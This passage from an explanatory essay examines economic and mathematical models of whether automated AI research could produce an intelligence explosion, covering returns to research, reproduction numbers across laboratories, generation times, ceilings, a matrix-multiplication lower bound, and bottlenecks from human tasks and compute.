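Chan and colleagues illustrate the effect of a larger difference. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates for three fields of AI research, and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and growth becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months. A λ of 1.40 is peculiar because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while Jones's stepping-on-toes effect allows at most twice as fast. With λ capped at 1 and β still at 1.01, growth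 would be close to exponential. But λ and β were estimated from the same data, so changing only one of them is not a fair correction.

Whenever growth accelerates in this equation, A becomes infinite in a finite time. This happens in month 93 in the last column of the table, and in month 19 with the numbers from Chan and colleagues, less than two months after growth has become ten times as fast. The equation must fail before then, because each round of research takes some time and physical limits exist. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked such models against growth of only a few percent a year, far below the rates that matter here.

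### When people still do part of the research

In the cases so far, either people or AI systems do all the research. Ord mentions that a model can mix the two, with AI's share rising as efficiency improves. In the simplest mixture, human and AI labour are interchangeable, so L is the number of people plus C · A.

Even with the values that gave acceleration, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 (so r = 1.5), the growth rate can fall if people do most of the research. Suppose 100 people work with AI systems that do as much as another 50. A 1% rise in efficiency, A, increases the AI systems' labour by 1% but total labour by only a third of a percent. That speeds up research by 0.2%, while the same rise in A makes proportional progress 0.4% harder, so the growth rate falls. If the AI systems do as much as 400 people, total labour rises by 0.8% and research speeds up by 0.48%, which is enough to raise the growth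 rate.

Growth can accelerate without more people or chips once AI's share of total research labour reaches 1/r. That share is two thirds if r is 1.5 and one third if r is 3. If r is below one, no share is large enough. AI assistance speeds up research from the start, so a laboratory may notice a large benefit from AI long before any self-sustaining acceleration begins.

Cunningham and colleagues state the condition in a more general form that doesn't depend on how people and machines combine. They multiply three numbers:

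- the return to research;
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%;
- the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds one. Under full automation in the standard model, the last two numbers multiply to one, so the condition is r > 1. When people and AI systems share the work, the two numbers multiply to AI's share of the labour. If some tasks remain that only people can do, or if experiments run short of computing power, the second number can fall even as AI becomes more capable, so r would have to be higher.

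### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev arrives at a similar threshold in a different way. Burtsev asks whether a small unexpected improvement in a laboratory's AI leads to further improvements that are larger or smaller than the first, much as an epidemiologist asks how many people each infected person infects.

Burtsev's answer depends on three quantities. The first is the potential gain, or how much more productive research becomes when AI gets slightly better at it. The second is the share of this gain that survives the development process. Some gains get lost, for example because an AI system's idea fails its tests or because nobody builds it into the next model. The third is the hardening of the frontier, or how much less productive research becomes as capability advances. Burtsev writes σ for hardening, but h is easier to remember:

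reproduction number = potential gain × surviving share / h

If a 1% improvement could make research 0.8% more productive, but only three quarters of that gain is realised, productivity rises by 0.6%. If the same improvement makes further progress 0.4% harder, the reproduction number is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If only half of the 0.8% gain were realised, the number would be exactly one. Small improvements amplify from one development cycle to the next when the number is above one, and die away when it is below one.

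The figures 0.6 and 0.4 match the λ and β of the accelerating case because the quantities correspond. Burtsev measures capability by the logarithm of how cheaply a system can do a fixed set of tasks, which is close to the logarithm of A. When AI does all the research in Jones's equation, the realised gain is λ and the hardening is β, so the reproduction number is exactly r. (Burtsev's own r, λ and β stand for other things.) Burtsev's version is more general because the gain and the hardening can change as capability advances, and because it includes losses inside the laboratory. Because of these losses, a company could have an excellent AI researcher and still have a reproduction number below one if its review process or its experiments can't keep up.

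The baseline speed of research does not appear in the formula, so fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification. Suppose one laboratory's efficiency is growing at a continuous rate of 50% a year, with a hardening of 0.4 and a reproduction number of 1.05. Ignoring delays, its growth rate after a year will be 50.5%, a change too small for any benchmark to detect reliably. A second laboratory has the same hardening and a reproduction number of only 0.5, but it has so many people and chips that its efficiency is growing at a continuous rate of 200% a year. After a year its rate will have fallen to 143%, still nearly three times the first laboratory's. An observer who compared the two curves over that year would probably worry more about the second, even though only the first laboratory's growth rate is rising.

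Feedback can substantially speed up capability growth even when its reproduction number stays below the threshold of one. In one of Burtsev's simulations, capability rises towards an assumed limit, with artificial general intelligence set at 50% of that limit and superintelligence at 80%. Without feedback, capability reaches these levels after 24 and 96 years. With feedback that always stays below the threshold, it reaches them after about 21 and 74 years. Burtsev chose the parameters for illustration, not as a forecast.

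### Several laboratories together

AI companies read each other's papers, use the same software, hire each other's staff and sometimes have access to the same models. Burtsev finds that this exchange can make a group of laboratories self-amplifying even when none of them is self-amplifying alone.

Three similar laboratories can amplify their improvements as a group even if each has a reproduction number of only 0.6, meaning that an improvement worth 1 leads to further improvements worth 0.6 in the same laboratory. In isolation, each laboratory's effects shrink from 0.6 in the first cycle to 0.36 in the second and 0.22 in the third. But if each improvement also leads to improvements worth 0.25 in each of the other two laboratories, the total effect is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1 after one cycle and 1.21 after two.

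When the laboratories differ, their effects cannot simply be added, so Burtsev puts them in a matrix. Each entry is the effect of one laboratory on itself or another, divided by the hardening that the receiving laboratory faces. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix, the factor by which the whole pattern of improvements eventually grows per cycle, serves as the reproduction number.

Burtsev uses simulations to compare three ways of organising AI research, again with invented parameters and with the same two marks for general intelligence and superintelligence:

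| | Research effort | Years to first mark | Years from first to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 9.0 | 4.4 |

In the first row, the leading laboratory begins exactly at the threshold and shares little. In the second, open exchange, every laboratory is below the threshold alone, but they share a lot. In the third, global competition, rival blocs put in the most effort but exchange less, and advances take longer to pass between them. Global competition reaches the first mark soonest because of its extra effort. Open exchange has a third less effort but moves between the marks fastest, because more of each improvement reaches someone who can build on it.

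The simulations assume that a laboratory can add what it learns from others to what it discovers itself. But competing companies often find the same things at about the same time, and the second discovery then adds little, so exchange would contribute less than the matrix shows. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about measurements from a single company, because a reproduction number below one at each company would not rule out self-amplification across the industry.

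### Reading the return from growth rates

Growth rates are still useful as long as one compares them with the growth of research effort. Jones's equation shows why. The growth rate of A is δ · L^λ / A^β, so the percentage by which this growth rate itself changes each year is:

λ × growth rate of L − β × growth rate of A

On a steady path the growth rate of A does not change, so this expression is zero. Rearranging gives:

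growth rate of A / growth rate of L = λ/β = r

If a field's research effort grows by 20% a year and its efficiency by a steady 30%, its return to research is 1.5. A field where effort grows by 2% and efficiency by 3% has the same return. Efficiency grows ten times more slowly in the second field, but growth would accelerate in both if AI took over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive the same ratio of growth rates for research effort as a whole, including computing power, without assuming constant exponents.

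Forethought makes a rough estimate of the return using many kinds of algorithms, not only those used in AI. Their median efficiency gain on large problems was 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees, used as a proxy for research effort, grew by around 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 4, which Forethought advises taking with "an especially large grain of salt". Most programmers and computer science graduates never try to invent a better algorithm, and if the number who do has grown faster than 7% a year, the true return is lower.

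The denominator also determines what kind of return the ratio measures. Chan and colleagues count only labour, because they want to know what happens when the workforce grows while the number of chips stays fixed. A return to labour and computing power together would be higher, but using it for a software intelligence explosion would be a mistake because it includes progress that came from adding chips.

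The ratio is exact only on a steady path. It understates the return while growth is speeding up and overstates it while growth is slowing down. For example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 again, suppose effort is growing at 20% a year but efficiency is so far growing at only 24%. The ratio is 1.2, although the true return is 1.5. The growth rate of efficiency is rising by 2.4% of itself each year, because the growth in effort more than offsets the rising difficulty.

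Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the ratio of efficiency growth to labour growth no longer measures r. Labour is then C · A with C fixed, so labour and efficiency grow at the same rate and the ratio is one, whether r is 0.75 or 1.5. An estimate of r has to come from a period in which research effort grew mainly for outside reasons, such as hiring, and such periods become rarer as AI takes over more of the work. After that, doubling times can show how λ compares with β. If one doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the previous doubling did, on the same chips, then λ exceeds β by 0.2. In practice companies keep adding chips, which also shortens the doublings, so the two effects would have to be separated first.

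## How long each round takes and where improvement stops

In Jones's equation with automated researchers, growth that speeds up always ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this result comes from the equation's assumptions and does not hold for self-improvement in general. The equation makes the speed of progress a power of A, which is convenient but arbitrary. It also treats progress as continuous, although a laboratory has to design, train and test each system before that system can help build the next. Changing either assumption allows growth to keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite.

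### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Suppose A rises at a speed of A·log(A). Its proportional growth rate is then log(A), which goes up as A does, so growth is faster than exponential. The solution is:

A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

A₀ is the starting value and t is time. The exponent grows exponentially, so the growth is doubly exponential. The table compares it with ordinary exponential growth and with a power slightly above one, all starting from 2.

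| Years | dA/dt = A | dA/dt = A·log(A) | dA/dt = A^1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 15 | 168 | 22 |
| 3 | 40 | 1.1 million | 97 |
| 4 | 109 | 27 quadrillion | 540 |
| Singularity | none | none | after 9.3 years |

The doubling times explain the last row. With A^1.1, the first doubling takes 0.62 years and each later one is 7% shorter than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take 9.3 years in total. With A·log(A), the first four doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 years. They shrink much faster at first, but the hundredth is only 1% shorter than the ninety-ninth, and the total time grows without limit. A thousand doublings take 6.9 years and a million take 13.8.

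Ord gives a test for any rule f(A) that links the speed of progress to the level of A. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the climb from A₀ to infinity takes:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If f(A) stays positive and this total is finite, growth has a singularity at t*. The total is infinite when f(A) is A·log(A) or A·log(A)·log(log(A)), but finite when it is A·log(A)^1.01. So only a very narrow range of rules gives faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity.

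Growth could fall in that band if A were the number of AI researchers at a laboratory and each one contributed in proportion to the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But duplicated work or rising difficulty could easily push growth out of the band, and Ord would treat the band as a minor case if progress were continuous.

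The integral also limits what data can show, because it covers every level of A up to infinity and measurements cover only a short range. An elasticity above one over that range is some evidence for an explosion, but slower growth later could still prevent it. An explosion could also follow a lower measured elasticity if growth sped up enough later.

### Rounds that take time

Ord calls the length of each step in a feedback process the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, feedback makes the sound louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. These steps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe them well. In AI research, a step can take months or years.

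If every round takes at least some fixed time, a singularity is impossible however large the gains are, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose A starts at 2 and each monthly round adds A². Over five months, A grows to 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and then about 10.7 trillion. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², A would reach infinity after half a month, before the first round ended.

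Doubling times can be misleading. In the fifth month A doubles more than 21 times, about once every 34 hours, and in later months the doubling time shrinks towards zero, even though each round still takes a month. A shrinking doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but a singularity is possible only if the rounds themselves get shorter.

Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. A passes every bound before a fixed date if, and only if:

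- the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total;
- the gains from all the rounds add up to an infinite one.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Suppose the rounds last 1 month, 1/2 month, 1/3 month and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it grows to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, at just over two months, it has 620 digits. But A is still finite on every date, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total and so only finitely many rounds finish by any given date.

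Now suppose the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 months, which is barely shorter than 1/n, and adds only 1/n to A. The rounds take about 100.6 months in total, while the sum of the gains still has no limit, so there is a singularity. After 100 months A has risen by only about 500, and it passes every bound in the following 18 days. We therefore can't infer much from a singularity about how fast growth is at the levels anyone is likely to see.

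### From Solomonoff's computers to a shortest round

Solomonoff's self-accelerating computers double in speed after 2 years, then after 1 more year, then after another half year, and so on. The rounds add up to four years and the speed has no limit, so there is a singularity at year 4.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speeds need not grow exponentially for this to happen, as Ord recounts. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2 years, then 2/4, then 2/9, and the total is about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the rounds take 2 years, then 2/2, then 2/3, and the total grows without limit. A hundred rounds then take about ten years, and a million take 29. For the total to stay finite, speeds have to outgrow n·log(n)·log(log(n)) and so on, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. The same chain of logarithms separates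 the continuous rules.

Making faster chips takes more than thought. Keeping Moore's law going has required more and more researchers and capital, and factories can't switch to a new generation instantly. If no chip generation can take less than three months, Solomonoff's rounds last 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later round also lasts 3 months. At year 4, when speed becomes infinite in his version, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. After that, their speed multiplies by 16 every year.

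With a minimum generation time of this kind, growth is exponential instead of reaching a singularity, provided each round still brings the same proportional gain. If each round adds only a fixed amount, growth is linear. Ord thinks a minimum very likely exists, though it differs between feedback loops. Replacing extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest chips, would take decades. Better pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, takes months. A new scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds. The quickest loops also improve the least. For example, an agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will soon run out of useful changes if the model inside stays the same.

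### Does training set the pace?

Training time is the most obvious candidate for a lower limit on how long each round takes. If a training run takes three months, AI researchers who think a thousand times faster would still wait three months to learn whether their next model is better. In their Forethought study of automated AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered the reply that better systems also shorten training. An AI system that makes training more efficient lets its successor finish training sooner, and that successor can do the same for the next model.

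The reply works, but a developer can't use the same efficiency gain both to shorten training and to improve the model. Suppose research takes no time, the first training run takes three months, and each round makes training 21% more efficient. If a developer uses the whole gain to train a better model, every run takes three months, and effective training compute (the computing power used multiplied by training efficiency) grows 21% per run. If the developer splits the gain evenly between the two uses, effective compute grows only 10% per run, but each run is about 9% shorter than the last.

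The second developer trails for a little over two years and then pulls ahead. Even infinitely many of its runs would take only 33 months in total, so in theory it reaches a singularity. A company under pressure to release the best model this year might still choose the first plan. The example also assumes that automated researchers can keep finding another 21% in less and less time, which requires the feedback to more than offset the rising difficulty.

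If no training run can take less than one week, the second developer reaches that limit after about two and a half years. Even if each later round then yields only a 10% gain, all of which goes into the model, the developer's effective compute still grows 142-fold per year. So retraining doesn't have to prevent an acceleration, and even a fairly strict minimum leaves growth far above anything the industry has experienced. The minimum does rule out the singularity. Ord notes that Eth and Davidson never claimed that training could keep getting shorter forever.

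### What a change of scale alters

The same progress in chess can look linear in Elo points and exponential in odds, and the choice of scale still matters when progress speeds up. If a program's yearly Elo gain rose by 10% a year, its progress would be roughly exponential in Elo and faster than exponential in odds. Ord works out which conclusions depend on such a choice of scale.

The threshold for faster-than-exponential growth depends on the scale of measurement. For example, if a quantity grows doubly exponentially, its logarithm grows only exponentially. The threshold for a singularity stays the same under any change of measure, including taking logarithms, as long as neither measure can grow without bound unless the other does.

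The condition r > 1 in the growth equation marks where growth becomes faster than exponential, so whether it holds can depend on the scale used to measure growth. For efficiency the condition has a clear meaning, because doubling efficiency doubles the work a given chip can do. Nobody has a comparable unit for intelligence, so a claim that intelligence is growing faster than exponentially may be true on one reasonable scale and false on another.

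Some measures of capability can go to infinity without much else changing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. If a system has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, its 50% time horizon is about 69 hours when that chance is 1%, about 693 hours when it is 0.1%, and infinite when it is zero. Over the same range, its reliability on one-hour tasks rises from 99% to 99.9% to 100%.

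Perfect reliability on routine computer work would be very valuable, but it would not show that a system could learn continually, learn from few examples or think of something original. Another system might still do much harder tasks with much less computing power. Perfect reliability also would not shorten a round of research, because a time horizon measures the length of the tasks a system can complete, not how fast it works. The benchmark METR uses to measure time horizons has no tasks longer than 16 hours, and METR says the current version can't estimate horizons beyond that.

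Effective compute has a related weakness. Much recent progress came from training models on problems whose answers a program can check. With unlimited effective compute, a system might solve every such problem and still be weak at work that nobody knows how to grade automatically.

### Ceilings

Jones's equation can slow growth but never stop it, because the same proportional rule applies at every level of A. Anyone who expects improvement to stop has to add a ceiling, K, usually by multiplying the growth rate by 1 − A/K. Growth then slows toward zero as A approaches K. When A is 1% of K, growth is still 99% as fast as it would be without a ceiling, so a ceiling is hard to detect when A is far below it.

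Ord lists several levels at which AI could stop improving. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and could not predict chaotic systems. Resources are finite, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits of computing, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of what another design could achieve with the same computing power. Training data may lack skills and context that people never write down. Improvement could also stall much earlier because the AI system that began the process has some weakness, or because the system becomes too complicated to improve.

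These ceilings are at very different heights, and improvement stops at the lowest one the system can't get around. An intelligence explosion could therefore end far short of omniscience. Some ceilings are temporary, since a better chip design or a new kind of algorithm would remove them.

### A proved floor under one cost

Matrix multiplication makes up most of a neural network's computation, and the limit on how far better algorithms can reduce its growth in operations is now known exactly. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can approach, and it must be at least 2 because the answer has n² entries. In November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so the number of operations needed for very large matrices can never grow more slowly than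 n^2.25.

OpenAI proved one half of the result in October, showing that algorithms can come as close to 9/4 as anyone likes. Outside researchers have re-proved this half. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gave a version that holds for every number system with the usual four operations, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gave an explicit algorithm.

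The November half shows that nothing can do better. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, any exact arithmetic circuit needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions and subtractions are free. The argument is by contradiction. Mathematicians had already proved a minimum size for networks that check several separate lists for repeated entries, and an exponent below 9/4 would make it possible to compress these networks below that size. The proof checker Lean has confirmed the bound for circuits without division, while the extension to circuits with division rests on the written argument.

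For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the textbook method uses a trillion multiplications, and any method needs at least 500 million. The count can therefore fall by at most a factor of 2,000. An AI system that improved only this one operation could halve the count at most ten times, however intelligent it was. Strassen's 1969 method already reduces the count by a factor of about six at that size.

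The history of the matrix multiplication exponent shows how hard it is to recognise a limit before reaching it. By 2026 researchers were making tiny gains. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* lists the last two records before OpenAI's as 2.371339 and 2.371177, and someone extrapolating from them could have concluded that the true limit was close to 2.371. OpenAI then started from identities for multiplying polynomials and lowered the exponent by about 750 times as much as the previous step had. The apparent plateau reflected the limits of one family of methods, and it took a proof to find the real, lower limit. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that the complexity researcher Scott Aaronson was most surprised that anyone could prove the exponent is above 2 at all.

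The floor is a weak constraint on AI progress as a whole. It describes how the number of operations grows as matrices get larger, not what a chip can do today. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October proofs, notes that the original argument for 9/4 identifies no matrix size at which the method would be competitive. Earlier record-setters were no more practical. According to *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (2024), the best of them relied on building blocks with more entries than the visible universe has atoms. The bound also leaves room for improvement at small sizes. For 4-by-4 matrices, it requires only 12 multiplications, while the best method that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found in 2025 uses 48.

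More importantly, the theorem covers only exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices, and a developer can change the task. For example, *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (Chen, 2026) shows that checking a proposed product with no chance of error has the same exponent as computing it, 9/4. An older test multiplies both sides of the proposed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and needs only about n² steps. It misses a wrong answer at most half the time, so twenty independent repetitions miss it less than once in a million.

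AI developers have similar freedom. They can tolerate rounding errors, use smaller models, or choose designs that multiply fewer matrices. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach GPT-2's level has fallen 700-fold since 2019. None of that fall came from the matrix multiplication methods with the record exponents, because no practical program uses them. A proved limit on one component limits the whole only if there is no way to do without it.

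### Phases of an explosion

Ord describes the likely course of an intelligence explosion that has both a minimum generation time and a ceiling. Human researchers first produce exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Improvement then fades as the system approaches its ceiling.

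The developer who split its efficiency gains illustrates the later phases. Its effective compute grows twelvefold over about two and a half years, while its training runs shorten from three months to one week. Suppose the ceiling is a million times the starting level, and each weekly run adds 10% at first and less near the ceiling. Effective compute then takes another 2.3 years to reach half the ceiling, a further increase of about 42,000-fold. Nearly all the progress in this example comes after the growth rate has stopped rising, so it would be a serious mistake to treat the end of the acceleration as the end of the danger.

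Progress could be dangerously fast without accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and the curve of progress kept its shape, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers. These reports would show whether the rounds are still getting shorter and how far they are from the shortest that anyone thinks possible, though they would not reveal the ceiling.

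## Bottlenecks: human researchers, computing power and narrow skill

Research projects need several things at once, and a large supply of one does little good when another runs short. The growth equation leaves this out because it adds all research labour into one number, so in the equation enough copies of a mediocre AI researcher can replace anyone or anything a project needs.

Suppose a research project has ten tasks, each of which takes a person one day. If an AI system does nine of them ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 days instead of ten. If it does them a hundred times as fast, the project takes 1.09 days. However fast the AI gets, the project takes at least one day, because a person still does the tenth task. That task began as a tenth of the project's time, but it takes up 53% in the first case and 92% in the second.

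Economists call such inputs complements. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Here, it is the percentage by which a laboratory that minimizes its costs would raise its ratio of machines to researchers if researchers' wages rose by 1% relative to the price of machines. At an elasticity of zero, the work needs both in fixed proportions. Below one, adding more of a single input raises output only up to a ceiling. Above one, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other.

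A bottleneck can cap research output at very different levels, so knowing that one exists tells us very little about how much AI labour could raise output. When people keep a tenth of the tasks and the elasticity is zero, unlimited AI labour multiplies research output by ten. At an elasticity of 0.61 the multiple is 366, because the laboratory can partly compensate for the limited human labour, for instance by running many more automated analyses for each human judgement.

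### Essential and hard to improve

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this reasoning to the whole economy. They treated AI as the latest stage of an automation process more than 200 years old, and borrowed the economist William Baumol's idea that as machines make some tasks cheap, the tasks machines can't do account for a growing share of the cost. Growth then depends on what is essential but hard to improve, and even great progress elsewhere matters little. According to Tadepalli, this is why Aghion and colleagues emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

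Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people are not 100 million times more productive than in the 1970s, even though they have 100 million times more transistors. Machines that improve quickly are still valuable, however. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, split past American growth into its sources and find that the productivity of capital grew at least five percentage points a year faster than labour productivity and general productivity combined. They conclude that automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. The benefit therefore depends on both how many tasks move and how fast the machines improve.

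### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli applies the same split to AI research and replaces the single quantity of labour in Jones's equation with a large set of tasks that complement one another. People can do all of these tasks, while AI can do a share α, which measures its capability. AI's efficiency determines how much AI labour the chips supply.

Two limits then apply to research output. It can't exceed the combined labour of people and AI systems, and it can't exceed a ceiling that comes from the tasks only people can do:

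ceiling = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which lies between zero and one. Tadepalli's main value for σ is 0.61, borrowed from a model of the wider economy. The table uses the model with that value to show research output as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone.

| AI labour (human labour = 1) | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
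|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

Increasing the amount of AI labour can't substitute for widening the range of tasks AI can do, or vice versa. When AI can do half the tasks, increasing AI labour from 10 to 1,000 raises output by only 36%. Going from 90% of tasks to 99% doesn't raise output when AI labour is 10, because the same computing power has to cover more tasks.

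An explosion needs both to continue. In this model, A is the general level of AI technology, and a 1% rise in A increases AI labour by η% and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ%. The smaller share raises the ceiling by μ/(1−σ)%. In the long run, research output follows whichever grows more slowly, AI labour or the ceiling. Duplication (λ) and rising difficulty (β) work as they do in Jones's equation, so growth keeps accelerating only if both of these returns exceed one:

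efficiency return = λη / β

capability return = λμ / ((1−σ)β)

Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers. If the efficiency return is high enough but the capability return is not, AI researchers multiply, but the tasks that still require humans slow them down. If only the capability return is high enough, AI researchers take on more and more tasks, but their number stays fixed, so their progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

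These conditions don't require full automation. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the tasks, but growth can still become infinite in finite time if that share shrinks fast enough. This weakens the usual reassurance that humans will remain essential for something. A condition based on the speed of automation is also more practical than one based on full automation, because researchers can already observe that speed.

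### From time horizons to task shares

Nobody outside the AI companies has a full list of AI research tasks, let alone a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli therefore estimates the automated share from METR's time horizons, in four steps:

1. Rank tasks by how long a skilled person takes, and assume that an AI system can do every task shorter than its 50% time horizon and no longer task.
2. Weight the tasks by hours, so that one eight-hour task counts as much as eight one-hour tasks.
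3. Fit a curve to the long tasks. Above four hours, the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls roughly as T^(−1.31), so each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.
4. Combine this with the growth of time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, but count only 46% of that growth. The rest came from larger training runs, which a software intelligence explosion can't rely on.

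If people still do 20% of the work, one doubling of the horizon cuts their share to about 8%, and a second cuts it to about 3%. With the software part of the trend alone, the human-only share falls by about 69% a year, and the ceiling on research output doubles 4.3 times a year. The number of staff at leading AI companies, Tadepalli's measure of research effort, has doubled about 1.24 times a year. Dividing 4.3 by 1.24 gives a capability return of 3.45.

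The curve is fitted to little data. METR has measured human completion times for 96 of the tasks that Tadepalli uses, but only 15 of them take more than four hours and none takes more than 18.5. If the fit starts at one hour instead of four, the exponent drops from 1.31 to 0.52, each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work, and the capability return drops to about 1.4. If the tasks must also be combined in fixed proportions (σ = 0), the return drops to about 0.5.

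Ranking tasks by length is a bigger worry. METR's tasks are scored automatically, have a clear scope and require little outside context. Choosing which of five ideas deserves the next month of computing power might take an experienced researcher ten minutes, so a ranking by length would put it among the first tasks to be automated. But it could stay a human task long after AI systems have taken over week-long programming jobs.

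### Efficiency, and the 49%

For efficiency, the relevant measure is how fast the computing power needed to run AI on a fixed task falls. Tadepalli combines four estimates, of which only the first measures running costs:

| What the estimate measures | Doublings of efficiency per year | Weight | Efficiency return on this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, net of cheaper hardware | 1.7 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
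| Computing power for training language models | 1.4 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing power for training image classifiers | 1.3 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Language-model training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.1 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The weighted average is 1.33 doublings a year. Dividing by 1.24 gives an efficiency return of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The capability return of 3.45 has an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The central estimates therefore meet both conditions, though the efficiency estimate does so only narrowly, and both intervals include returns below one.

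Tadepalli then draws all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the draws.

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the chance of a software intelligence explosion. The figure is a share of draws from distributions chosen to span the published evidence, and other distributions would give a different figure. No draw in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produces an explosion, while 85% of draws in the fastest fifth do. The result therefore depends heavily on how much weight each row of the table above deserves, which is a matter of judgement. The data are also noisy and describe past AI development rather than current practice. A probability would also have to account for the chance that the model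 is wrong.

In the model, Tadepalli counts AI with better judgement than the best human researchers only as more efficient at an existing task, so the results can't show an explosion that starts from superhuman research judgement. The model also doesn't fit a world in which AI research is fully automated, which some experts expect within a few years. More seriously, it uses computing power only to run AI researchers and treats experiments as needing none.

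That omission also affects the efficiency return of 1.07. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth attributes all the progress to staff, although companies were also buying far more chips for experiments. Including those chips in research effort raises the growth of that effort from 1.24 to about 1.66 doublings a year, which lowers the return to 0.80. The 0.80 still includes progress that came from adding chips.

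Tadepalli concludes that the rate of efficiency progress is the most valuable thing to measure. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens in the model, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs. Tadepalli also thinks regulation could act on efficiency, since cutting the efficiency return by about 6% from its central estimate would lower it to one and rule out an explosion in the model. But the interval for that estimate runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so a regulator could not tell whether a 6% cut had been enough.

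### Can researchers replace experiments?

Better researchers could save computing power by choosing experiments more carefully, designing them better or running them at a smaller scale. Or every good idea may eventually need a test that uses a lot of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines what follows in each case, assuming that AI can do everything a human researcher does and that the stock of chips is fixed.

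If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute is above one, growth explodes when the return to research, r, is above the usual threshold of one. If the elasticity is exactly one, r has to exceed one divided by labour's weight in research, so a weight of one third requires an r above 3. If the elasticity is below one, no value of r is high enough, because a fixed number of experiments caps research effort. Growth could then explode only if ideas got easier to find as technology advanced. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because it would mean human researchers alone could produce an explosion.

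One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose over that period, while the price of computing power fell steeply. If companies respond by shifting strongly towards computing power, the two inputs are probably substitutes. On this basis, the study put the elasticity at 2.58, far above one.

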